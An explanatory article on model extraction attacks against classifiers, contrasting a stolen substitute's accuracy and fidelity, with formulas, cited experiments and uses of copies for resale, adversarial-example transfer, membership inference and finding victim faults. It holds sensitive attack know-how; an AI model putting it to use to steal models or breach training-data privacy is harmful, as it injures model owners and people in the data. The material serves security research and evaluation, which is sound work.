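# Accuracy versus fidelity in stolen substitute models

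## Copying a model through its answers, and two ways to score the copy

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without being able to inspect its workings. The model under attack is called the victim, and the copy is called the substitute. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" and "fox" for photographs. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) counted 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of models, 47 of which attack image classifiers.

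Outsiders can copy a model because of how companies sell access to it. The owner keeps the model on a server, and customers' programs send it inputs and receive answers through an application programming interface (API). Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied such services when Google charged at least $0.50 for 1,000 queries. They placed their own models on Amazon's service and that of a smaller firm, BigML, to serve as test targets, and then copied them from outside. Copying a digit classifier on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

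The query budget is the number of inputs an attacker can send. Price and the risk that a burst of queries will expose the attacker both limit the budget, but it can still be very large. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude language models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

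Breaking into the server and taking the model file is a separate kind of theft, a distinction that *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) also draws. It gives the thief the victim model itself, errors included, whereas a thief with only the answers usually has an approximation. How serious the theft is then depends on how good the approximation is, and in what respect.

### What an answer contains

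For each input a classifier first computes one number per class, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more the model favours that class. Logits can take any value, so a last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. Logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "fox" become probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A service gives a soft label if it returns all three percentages and a hard label if it returns only "cat". Some outputs fall between these two. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes five forms of output: the label alone, the label with its score, the few most likely classes with their scores, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits.

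Each conversion discards information. Logits of 14, 12 and 10 produce the same percentages as 4, 2 and 0, so the softmax removes their overall level. The hard label discards far more, since it would still be "cat" if the percentages were 40, 35 and 25. It also omits the model's ranking of the wrong answers, which a soft label keeps. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier is very unlikely to mistake it for a garbage truck, but is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

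Commercial services still return scores. A sample answer in the documentation for AWS's image-labelling service, *Rekognition / Client / detect_labels*, lists a lighthouse at 98.4629, rock at 79.2097 and sea at 75.061. Each number is a separate confidence score, and they add up to more than 100 because one picture can contain all three. They are therefore not a soft label in the strict sense, but an attacker can train on them in much the same way.

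The terminology can mislead anyone comparing attacks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) uses "soft-label setting" to mean that the attacker sees raw logits, which is more than most services reveal.

### Training a copy, or solving for it

In learning-based extraction the attacker collects inputs, sends them to the victim, stores each one with the answer that comes back, and trains a substitute on the resulting pairs. The training is the ordinary kind. A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, its parameters, most of which are called weights. The attacker starts from some initial setting, often random, runs a batch of inputs through the substitute, and measures how far its probabilities $p$ lie from the victim's answers $q$. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss:

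$$H(q,p) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

If the victim's answer is the hard label "cat", then $q$ is 1 for "cat" and 0 elsewhere, and the loss is about 0.51 when the substitute gives "cat" a probability of 60% and about 0.11 when it gives 90%. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. In a procedure called gradient descent, the program shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch, and repeats this many thousands of times.

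A model's owner trains it in the same way, using labels that are supposed to be true. The attacker uses the victim's answers instead, which saves the expense of labelling a training set. But when the victim answers a query wrongly, the substitute trains on a wrong label.

Equation-solving extraction skips the training. The attacker treats each numerical answer as an equation in the victim's unknown parameters and computes them. The simplest case is logistic regression, a classifier for two classes that multiplies each of $d$ input numbers by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and turns the sum into a probability:

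$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

The attacker chose $x$ and observed $p$, so only $w$ and $\beta$ are unknown, and the right-hand equation is linear in them. There are $d+1$ unknowns, and Tramèr and colleagues note that $d+1$ random queries will very probably determine them. For example, three queries can recover a model with two input numbers, up to rounding. If the input (0, 0) returns 0.5, then $\beta$ is 0. If (1, 0) then returns 0.731 and (0, 1) returns 0.269, the weights are 1 and −1.

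This arithmetic doesn't work with hard labels, because each answer shows only whether $w\cdot x+\beta$ is above or below zero. Tramèr and colleagues still used labels alone to build copies that agreed with the victim models on more than 99% of the input space for several types of model, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with equation solving.

Attackers who want a deep network's weights have to recover them piece by piece, because the network does not reduce to a single linear system. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies these attacks separately, as "recovery attacks". As in equation solving, the attacker computes the victim's parameters from its outputs instead of fitting a new model to them.

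### Distillation: the same procedure with the owner's consent

Developers often have legitimate reasons to train one model on another's outputs. Most commonly, they want a small model that is cheaper to run and performs almost as well as a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named this distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. In one experiment, which used images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller network made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74.

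Their method first softens the teacher's answers by dividing every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. At $T = 4$, the 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% of the earlier example become roughly 51%, 31% and 19%, so the small probabilities have more influence on training. An attacker who sees only the probabilities can do the same by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to one. Jagielski and colleagues did this in their attacks, with a temperature of 1.5.

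Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues say a distillation method carries over to model stealing when the student receives only the teacher's outputs and starts training after the teacher has finished. This excludes methods in which the student sees the teacher's internal layers or learns alongside a teacher still in training. Hinton and his co-authors got better results by mixing in some true labels, but *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) leaves them out of its main experiments, which brings those close to the attacker's position. Some of its experiments are self-distillation, in which student and teacher have the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers and connections). The experimenters also had the teacher's logits and training data, so a student that still fails to match its teacher is a bad sign for an attacker who uses the same method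 with fewer of these advantages.

In the digit experiment, the student made 74 errors and the teacher made 67, but these counts don't show how many errors the two have in common. The student may have repeated nearly all of the teacher's errors, or it may have avoided many of them and made others of its own.

### Being right and agreeing with the victim

Two scores distinguish these possibilities. Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th of $N$ test inputs, $y_i$ its true label, $v(x_i)$ the victim's label for it and $s(x_i)$ the substitute's. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

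$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)=y_i] \qquad\qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)=v(x_i)]$$

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the substitute gives the true label, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the victim's label. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) stress in *Attackers Can Do Better* that shared mistakes count towards fidelity just as shared correct answers do. A tester who has inputs with known true labels can measure accuracy without further contact with the victim. Measuring fidelity requires the victim's answer to every test input, but no true labels.

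Papers use these words differently. Tramèr and colleagues call agreement with the victim "extraction accuracy", which is fidelity as defined here. Stanton and colleagues measure fidelity as "top-1 agreement" and discuss accuracy as generalisation. A figure of 99% therefore means little unless the reader knows what the substitute was compared with. Top-1 agreement ignores confidence, so a substitute that gives "cat" 40% agrees fully with a victim that gives it 87%, provided "cat" comes first in both.

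Each score applies only to the inputs used to compute it. Jagielski and colleagues therefore define fidelity relative to a chosen distribution of inputs, such as ordinary photographs or photographs deliberately altered to fool a classifier. *SoK* (2026), a recent review of attacks that exploit models' explanations of their answers, warns that a copy of a decision tree can score well on natural test data while lacking branches that no natural input reaches. The review recommends also testing on points drawn evenly from the whole input space when researchers claim that an attack has recovered the victim's function.

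The limiting case of fidelity is functional equivalence, in which $s(x) = v(x)$ for every possible input, so fidelity is 100% on any test set. The two models need not have identical weights. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer the same. An attacker who sees only answers cannot detect the difference, so functional equivalence is the most that queries can achieve. A functionally equivalent copy also has exactly the victim's accuracy. Stanton and colleagues similarly note that in distillation, a student can outperform its teacher only by failing to match it.

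Functional equivalence is hard to confirm. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has both sets of weights, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Researchers instead compare the networks' answers on a sample of inputs. Ito and colleagues count two classifiers as equivalent up to $\epsilon$ if they give the same label with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ on inputs from a stated distribution. Their copies of small networks agreed with the victims on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs, which is very high fidelity on one distribution but weaker than strict equivalence.

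### Three boundaries

Jagielski and colleagues illustrate the difference between the scores with a drawing. Points of two classes lie scattered on a plane, and a classifier is simply a line, with everything on one side going to one class and everything on the other side to the other. A solid blue line is the victim. It is imperfect: as Jagielski and Papernot, in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’*, explain, two red crosses and two blue dots fall on the wrong side of it. (They call the blue line the "true decision boundary", by which they mean the victim's own boundary and not the correct one.)

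A green line runs close to the victim's blue line but doesn't coincide with it. No data point lies between the two, so they classify every point alike, including the four that both get wrong. An orange line classifies every point correctly. If there were twenty points in all, the green substitute would have 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy, the same accuracy as the victim, while the orange one would have 80% fidelity and 100% accuracy. Only an exact copy of the blue line would be functionally equivalent to the victim, because a new point could land between blue and green.

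The four misplaced points account for the whole difference between green and orange, and one such point is enough to show the conflict. Suppose the victim labels a photograph of a fox "dog". A substitute that answers "fox" has corrected the error, which raises its accuracy and lowers its fidelity. A substitute that answers "dog" has copied the error, with the opposite effect. Answering "cat" would lower both scores, and no answer can raise both, because the true label and the victim's label differ. Whether an attacker would prefer "fox" or "dog" depends on what the copy is for.

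Accuracy and fidelity can conflict only on images that the victim mislabels, because when the victim is correct, the true label is also the faithful one. The largest victim that Jagielski and colleagues attacked was an image classifier with 193 million parameters. It ranked the correct label first for 84.2% of test images in ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. On each of the remaining 15.8%, a copy can be accurate, faithful or neither, but not both.

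## What the copy is for, and which score matters

Jagielski and colleagues sort attackers by motive. Thieves want what the victim can do without paying for it, so they should prefer accuracy. Reconnaissance attackers use the copy to prepare a further attack on the victim, for instance on its reliability or on the privacy of the people in its training data, so they should prefer fidelity. But reconnaissance covers several jobs, and a copy that is faithful enough for one can be useless for another.

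### Resale and private use

A firm that pays for every query can save money by running its own copy of the model, and a competitor can sell access to a copy. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) describes the benefit as financial, since the copy replaces the commercial service. The copy's users want correct answers and have no reason to care which mistakes the victim model would have made.

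The thief therefore benefits when the copy corrects the victim's errors. Jagielski and colleagues define the thief's goal as matching or exceeding the victim's accuracy, and call it the easiest of the goals they consider because the copy need not reproduce any mistakes. Accuracy matters only on the inputs that the thief's own users will send. Someone who copies a general animal classifier to sort pictures from forest cameras loses nothing if the copy fails on tropical fish.

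The owner's loss also depends on what the thief could have built without access to the victim model. In their attack on the large ImageNet classifier, Jagielski and colleagues counted the theft as a success only if the copy outperformed a model trained directly on ImageNet's public labels. By that standard, a copy with 90% accuracy is a small loss to the owner if training on public data would also have produced 90%.

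### Inputs that fool the victim

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network classifies one of them as a yield sign.

Attackers who have a model's weights can find such changes with the same calculus that training uses. They leave the parameters alone and compute how the loss $L$ would change with each pixel of the image $x$, whose correct label is $y$. The fast gradient sign method then shifts every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

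$$x' = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within $\epsilon$. Neither method works directly on a victim that returns only answers, so the attacker runs one of them on the substitute and sends the altered image to the victim. If the image fools the victim too, it has transferred. For this purpose, the two models must respond alike to small alterations, so the relevant score is fidelity on slightly altered images.

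Jagielski and colleagues tested transfer from near-exact copies, which they made largely by solving for the victims' weights. The victims had one hidden layer and 50,000 to 400,000 parameters, and the copies agreed with them on 99.31% to 100% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The attack took 20 PGD steps and could change each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by at most 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The transfer rate was 100% for every copy, as expected, because an image that fools a model also fools an exact duplicate. But Jagielski and colleagues gave no rates for poorer copies under the same settings, so the experiment doesn't show how much fidelity an attacker needs.

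Papernot and colleagues had already succeeded with far rougher copies. Their victim was a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, had trained and hosted for them. It was 94.97% accurate and returned hard labels. They started one substitute from 150 MNIST images and a second from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. Over six rounds, they trained each substitute, altered its training images in the directions that most affected its answers, and had the victim label the results. The substitutes were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate. Yet with $\epsilon = 0.3$, the victim misclassified 84.24% of the images crafted on the first and 78.72% of those crafted on the second.

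They did not report fidelity, but the accuracies set an upper limit on it. If the victim is right on 95% of images and the substitute on 81%, the two must disagree on at least 14%. The substitutes' fidelity was therefore at most about 86% and 72%, assuming MetaMind's accuracy estimate also holds for the test images. Their transfer rates are still not comparable with those of Jagielski and colleagues, because they allowed three times as much change per pixel and included images that the victim would have misclassified without any alteration.

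In Papernot and colleagues' digit experiments, more accurate substitutes tended to transfer better. They attacked one victim through nine substitutes with different architectures, whose accuracy ranged from 68.99% to 82.81% and whose transfer rates ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. The correlation between the two is about 0.88, or about 0.81 without the substitute that shared the victim's architecture, though nine substitutes are few and accuracy is only a stand-in for fidelity. Papernot and colleagues themselves concluded that "there is no strong correlation between substitute accuracy and transferability", based on a further test on traffic signs in which a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as two with 71.42%.

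Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, measured fidelity and transfer together. They used a hardware flaw to read part of the victim's weights from computer memory, rather than querying the victim, and this gave them substitutes of varying quality for the same victim. They then altered images using seven PGD steps on each substitute, with $\epsilon = 0.031$, and recorded the victim's accuracy on those images, where lower accuracy means better transfer.

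| Victim's task | Substitute's fidelity | Victim's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 73.59% | 62.58% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 78.24% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 87.54% | 5.69% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 90.64% | 1.89% |
| Traffic signs | 98.01% | 68.28% |
| Traffic signs | 98.77% | 43.5% |

On the photographs, most of the improvement in the attack came between 78% and 88% fidelity. Some of it may be due to the stolen weights, since the more faithful substitutes also shared more of these with the victim. On the traffic signs, the victim still classified 43.5% of altered images correctly when the substitute had 98.77% fidelity, compared with 4.32% when the attack used the victim's own weights. Rakin and colleagues attribute this to the larger images. The task was also so easy that a substitute built without stolen weights agreed with the victim on 98% of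 test images, so test-set fidelity could barely distinguish a close copy from a merely competent model.

In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) found similar gaps in attacks that used only queries and hard labels. They also measured targeted transfer, in which the victim must give a wrong answer chosen in advance. Two substitutes for the same digit classifier had test fidelities of 96.1% and 98.4% but targeted transfer rates of 11.4% and 50.3%. A substitute for a classifier of clothing images had only 77.5% fidelity but a targeted transfer rate of 27.9%. A fidelity figure from one task therefore doesn't predict transfer on another.

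Another of their victims was a spiking neural network, which converts images into random pulses and so may answer the same query differently each time. The attacker got cleaner labels by sending each query five times and keeping the most common answer. This made the copy better for targeted attacks, raising their transfer rate from 1.9% to 12.0%, but test fidelity barely changed (90.2%, against 90.3% with single queries).

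*Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs the substitute to agree with the victim only near the image under attack. The attacker trains a substitute on the victim's soft labels, uses it to craft an altered image, and tries that image on the victim. If the image fails, the attacker adds it to the training set with the victim's answer and repeats the process. Lukyanov and colleagues prove that some attempt will eventually succeed under three conditions: the substitute closely matches the victim on every input queried so far, the gap between the two models' outputs changes at a limited rate near the original image, and the attacker can always fool the substitute. All the altered images lie in one small region, so eventually a new one falls very close to one the victim has already answered. The proof sets no limit on how many rounds this takes.

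Transfer also depends on what the models have in common. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), transfer between programs that detect faked images was strongly associated with shared pretraining, meaning both detectors started from the same publicly available model. According to the study, a low transfer rate may reflect a poor match between the two models rather than a robust victim.

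### Testing whether a record was in the training data

A membership inference attack tries to establish whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the victim's training data. It exploits the fact that models tend to be more confident on records they were trained on. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, measure confidence by comparing the probability of the true class $y$ with that of the likeliest wrong class:

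$$\phi = \log p_y - \log \max_{k\neq y} p_k$$

Suppose a victim gives a cat photograph 86.7% for "cat" and 11.7% for "dog", a score of 2.0, while the substitute gives it 40% and 35%, a score of 0.13. Both models label it a cat, but an attacker relying on the substitute would greatly underestimate the victim's confidence. This use requires the models to agree on probabilities as well as labels. Jagielski and colleagues add that the relevant inputs are natural data, including outliers.

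To interpret the victim's score on a record, the attacker has to estimate what the score would be with and without the record in the training data. The usual method is to train up to several hundred models independently of the victim. Du and colleagues instead trained ten models to match the victim's probabilities, then trained them further on selected records with true labels to see how confidence changes once a model has learned a record. In a test on CIFAR-10 that allowed one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, their attack identified 3.42% of the members, compared with 1.84% for the best earlier method, and used less than 5% of that method's computation. The rate is low, but if members and non-members were equally common, about 34 of every 35 records the attack flagged would be members.

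Ordinary distillation helped much less. In the same test, an attack called GLiRA, which uses distilled copies, identified 0.90% of members, while LiRA, a related attack that uses independent models, identified 0.94%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, GLiRA did better, identifying 3.88% against LiRA's 2.71%. Du and colleagues explain that a copy distilled on the attacker's own data imitates the victim only on records the victim never trained on. The attacker also needs to know how the victim behaves on records it did train on, and can't learn that from a faithful substitute alone.

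### Studying the victim's faults

An attacker might also want to know where the victim fails, for example which fraudulent payments a bank's filter lets through. Searching the victim directly takes one query per attempt, whereas the attacker can search a substitute without further queries. For this purpose the substitute needs to copy the victim's errors, because one that is always right reveals none of them, however high its fidelity.

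The inputs that matter are the ones the victim gets wrong, and the attacker usually doesn't know in advance which these are. The victim's outputs on these inputs are also the hardest to copy. Oliynyk and colleagues found that chance differences between training runs appear mainly on the victim's mistakes. An imperfect substitute can still narrow the search, because the attacker can check a suspected fault with one query to the victim, but it can't be used to find the faults it failed to copy.

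Some faults don't show in a model's labels. A network may learn internal features that reveal things unrelated to its task, such as a person's ethnicity in a model built to estimate age. Jagielski and colleagues list inspecting such features as one use of a functionally equivalent copy. A substitute that computes the same labels differently may not contain those features.

### Whether high fidelity is enough

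Zhao and colleagues take the usual view that a high-fidelity copy is highly valuable for further attacks. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, doubt that such a copy will reliably behave like the victim. Queries reveal the victim's answers on only a limited set of inputs, and many different models can fit those answers about equally well. Two models with the same fidelity may still treat a given person differently.

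The researchers trained one victim model on each of seven datasets: three of census records, three of medical images and one of sentences about finance. They copied each victim with two learning-based attacks. To get alternative copies without repeating the attacks, they applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to the substitutes. They used ten dropout rates from 1% to 10% and generated 5,000 variants at each rate, or 500 for the finance dataset.

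Two measures describe how much the variants differ. Let $h_0$ be the reference model (here the extracted substitute), $H$ the set of variants, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the test inputs.

$$\text{Discrepancy} = \max_{h\in H}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)] \qquad \text{Ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in H}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single variant disagrees with the reference. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with it. If 50 variants each change the answer for a different one of 100 people, discrepancy is 1% and ambiguity is 50%.

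The income task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Fidelity stayed above 91% under one attack and mostly above 85% under the other. At dropout rates of up to 3%, discrepancy was 8% to 10% and ambiguity was 20% to 74%. Differences in how the models treated white and Black people also varied across variants.

Ambiguity can only grow as one draws more variants, so the high figures are less alarming than they look. If each variant has a one-in-1,000 chance of changing a person's answer, 5,000 variants will almost certainly include one that does. In another census task, predicting whether people had stayed in the same home for a year, ambiguity ran from 40% to 100% even though discrepancy was close to zero. Discrepancy is the better guide to how far one copy might stray. Both measures compare variants with the substitute, so neither measures how often a copy disagrees with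 the victim. Fidelity does, and a copy with 91% fidelity disagrees with the victim on 9% of inputs.

The design also limits conclusions about real thefts. With one victim per dataset, the experiment can't show how much the results depend on the particular victim. The variants all come from a single substitute, which an attacker would normally use without dropout. Baltz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because dropout explores only models close to the substitute. That is plausible, but testing it would require stealing the same victim many times. They also don't test adversarial transfer. Still, their results give an attacker or an outside auditor good reason to check a copy's answer about a particular person or group against the victim before relying on it.

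| Use of the copy | Score needed | Inputs that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Resale or private use | Accuracy | Those the copy's own users will send |
| Fooling the victim | Fidelity under small alterations | Slightly altered versions of the inputs under attack |
| Testing for training records | Fidelity of probabilities as well as labels | The records in question and similar ones, outliers included |
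| Studying the victim's faults | Fidelity on the victim's errors | Those the victim gets wrong, including rare ones |

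## How accuracy and fidelity limit each other

The accuracies of the victim and the substitute on a test set limit the substitute's fidelity to an often narrow range. A reader can therefore estimate fidelity when a paper reports only accuracy, and can sometimes show that two published scores cannot both be correct.

### Five kinds of test input

Let $a$ be the victim's accuracy, $b$ the substitute's accuracy, $F$ the fidelity and $J$ the joint accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that both models get right. Oliynyk and colleagues introduced joint accuracy in *Attackers Can Do Better* and published all four numbers for many of their attacks. The four numbers divide the test set into five groups.

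The table below compares two substitutes for the same victim. The victim is a SimpleNet, a small architecture with about 5 million parameters, and it classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 91.76% accuracy. One substitute is also a SimpleNet. The other is a ResNet-34, which is about four times as large and was pretrained on ImageNet. Both learned from the victim's hard labels for 45,000 images.

| Group of test inputs | Share | ResNet-34 substitute | SimpleNet substitute |
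|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | $J$ | 90.35% | 87.02% |
| Only the victim right (lost answers) | $L = a-J$ | 1.41% | 4.74% |
| Only the substitute right (corrected errors) | $R = b-J$ | 5.94% | 3.25% |
| Same wrong label (copied errors) | $C = F-J$ | 1.60% | 3.59% |
| Different wrong labels | $D$, the rest | 0.70% | 1.40% |

The last three rows add up to the victim's error rate of 8.24%, or 824 of the 10,000 test images. The ResNet-34 corrected 594 of these errors, copied 160 and gave a different wrong label on 70. The SimpleNet corrected 325, copied 359 and gave a different wrong label on 140. It copied 43.57% of the victim's errors, compared with about 19% for the ResNet-34.

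The ResNet-34 has higher accuracy than the SimpleNet, 96.29% against 90.27%, and higher fidelity, 91.95% against 90.61%. Its fidelity is higher because it shares 333 more correct answers with the victim, which outweighs sharing 199 fewer errors. An attacker looking for the victim's faults would still do better with the SimpleNet, which copies more of them.

### The limits on fidelity

Fidelity is at least $a+b-1$. The victim is wrong on a fraction $1-a$ of the inputs and the substitute on a fraction $1-b$, so their errors together cover at most $(1-a)+(1-b)$ of the inputs. On the rest, both are right and therefore agree.

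The upper limit comes from the gap between the accuracies. If one model is right on 5% more inputs than the other, there must be at least 5% of inputs on which it is right and the other is wrong. The models disagree on all of these. Together the two limits are:

$$a+b-1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

For the ResNet-34 substitute, the limits on fidelity are 88.05% and 95.47%. When $a+b$ is at least 1, the distance between the limits is twice the error rate of the more accurate model, here 2 × 3.71 points. The two accuracies therefore leave only a narrow range for fidelity when either model makes few errors. If both models are 60% accurate, fidelity can be anything from 20% to 100%.

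A substitute that is always correct, like the orange line in Jagielski and colleagues' drawing, has accuracy $b=1$. The upper and lower limits on its fidelity then both equal $a$, so its fidelity is exactly the victim's accuracy. A substitute can reach perfect fidelity ($F=1$) only if it is as accurate as the victim ($b=a$), but even then it may fall short, since two models that are each 90% accurate may agree on as few as 80% of inputs.

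Two further identities follow from the table by subtraction:

$$F-b = C-R \qquad\qquad F-a = C-L$$

According to the first identity, the substitute's fidelity is higher than its accuracy if it copies more of the victim's errors than it corrects. Fidelity is 4.34 points lower than accuracy for the ResNet-34 and 0.34 points higher for the SimpleNet. According to the second identity, fidelity exceeds the victim's accuracy if the copied errors outnumber the inputs that the victim gets right and the substitute gets wrong.

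The limits are useful because few papers publish both scores. Of the 44 earlier papers that Oliynyk and colleagues tabulate, 26 report only accuracy, 6 only fidelity and 12 both. One attack they list, by Rosenthal and colleagues, produced a copy with 94.02% accuracy from a victim with 95.54%, so the copy's fidelity must lie between 89.56% and 98.48%. In an attack by Yuan and colleagues, the copy's accuracy was 69.64% and the victim's was 91.93%, which gives a range of 61.57% to 77.71%. Calculating these limits requires the victim's accuracy. In their separate review of how researchers evaluate attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a substitute's accuracy means little without the victim's, and recommend reporting fidelity as well.

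### When the scores rise together

If a substitute learns to correctly answer an input that only the victim had answered correctly, its accuracy and fidelity rise by the same amount. If it corrects an error that it used to share with the victim, its accuracy rises but its fidelity falls. The two scores therefore tend to rise together while the substitute still gets many inputs wrong that the victim gets right, and diverge later.

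The ResNet-34 copies of the SimpleNet victim follow this pattern as the query budget grows:

| Queries | Accuracy | Fidelity | Lost answers | Corrected errors | Copied errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.70% | 80.01% | 14.04% | 3.98% | 2.29% |
| 5,000 | 88.37% | 86.26% | 7.83% | 4.44% | 2.33% |
| 10,000 | 92.60% | 89.69% | 4.16% | 5.00% | 2.09% |
| 20,000 | 94.64% | 91.32% | 2.40% | 5.28% | 1.96% |
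| 45,000 | 96.29% | 91.95% | 1.41% | 5.94% | 1.60% |

Fidelity rose by almost 12 points between the smallest and largest budgets, entirely because of recovered answers, while copied errors fell by 30%. An attacker who tracked only fidelity would have seen steady progress and missed that the copy was becoming less useful for finding the victim's errors.

At 45,000 queries, the substitute had little room to gain fidelity without copying more of the victim's errors. Correcting its answer on every input that only the victim had labeled correctly would have raised fidelity to 93.36%. Any further gain would have required the substitute to adopt the victim's wrong labels, either in place of correct ones, which would have lowered its accuracy, or in place of different wrong ones, which would have left its accuracy unchanged.

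In the SimpleNet substitutes, copied errors rose instead of declining, from 2.32% of test images at 1,000 queries to 3.54% at 10,000, and then stayed almost level. The substitute's architecture therefore affects which errors it copies as well as how accurate it becomes.

### Whether the victim's accuracy caps fidelity

Oliynyk and colleagues concluded more broadly from their experiments that the victim's accuracy limits the fidelity of any substitute. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers: the SimpleNet, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. The victims returned only hard labels. Against each victim they trained 180 substitutes, one for every combination of three architectures, three image sources, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing queries.

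They then calculated how often a substitute reproduced the victim's correct answers, $J/a$, and how often it reproduced the wrong ones, $(F-J)/(1-a)$. The figures below are for substitutes that had the victim's architecture and used 45,000 queries from CIFAR-10.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Correct answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 94.83% | 43.57% | 90.61% |
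| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 98.44% | 21.13% | 93.50% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 98.18% | 51.40% | 96.84% |

All three substitutes reproduced the victim's correct answers far more reliably than its wrong ones. The SimpleNet victim made 824 errors and the pretrained one only 286, so a different choice of test images could shift the rates for wrong answers by several points, but not enough to close these gaps. Each combination has only one substitute, so variation between training runs remains unmeasured.

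Fidelity is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often the victim is right and wrong. If $r$ is the rate for correct answers and $w$ the rate for wrong ones,

$$F = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

If a substitute reproduces the victim's correct answers more often than its wrong ones, and both rates stay the same, fidelity rises with the victim's accuracy. For example, a substitute that reproduces 98% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones would have a fidelity of 92.2% against a victim with 90% accuracy, 95.1% against one with 95%, and 97.4% against one with 99%. Fidelity can exceed the victim's accuracy, as in the first two cases, unless the substitute reproduces none of the victim's errors.

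Oliynyk and colleagues based their claim on the same-architecture attacks, in all of which fidelity stayed below the victim's accuracy. But their ResNet-34 copy of the SimpleNet victim has 91.95% fidelity, compared with the victim's accuracy of 91.76%. The margin is only 19 images, because the copy gave the same wrong answer as the victim on 160 images and missed 141 that the victim got right.

Other results in their paper exceed the supposed limit by more. They also scored ResNet-18 substitutes on 5,000 images that an image-generating model had made for the attack. On these images, the SimpleNet victim was 88.46% accurate, and the substitutes' fidelity to it ranged from 88.66% to 90.80% across the query budgets. Across the three victims, fidelity exceeded the victim's accuracy in 12 of 15 cases.

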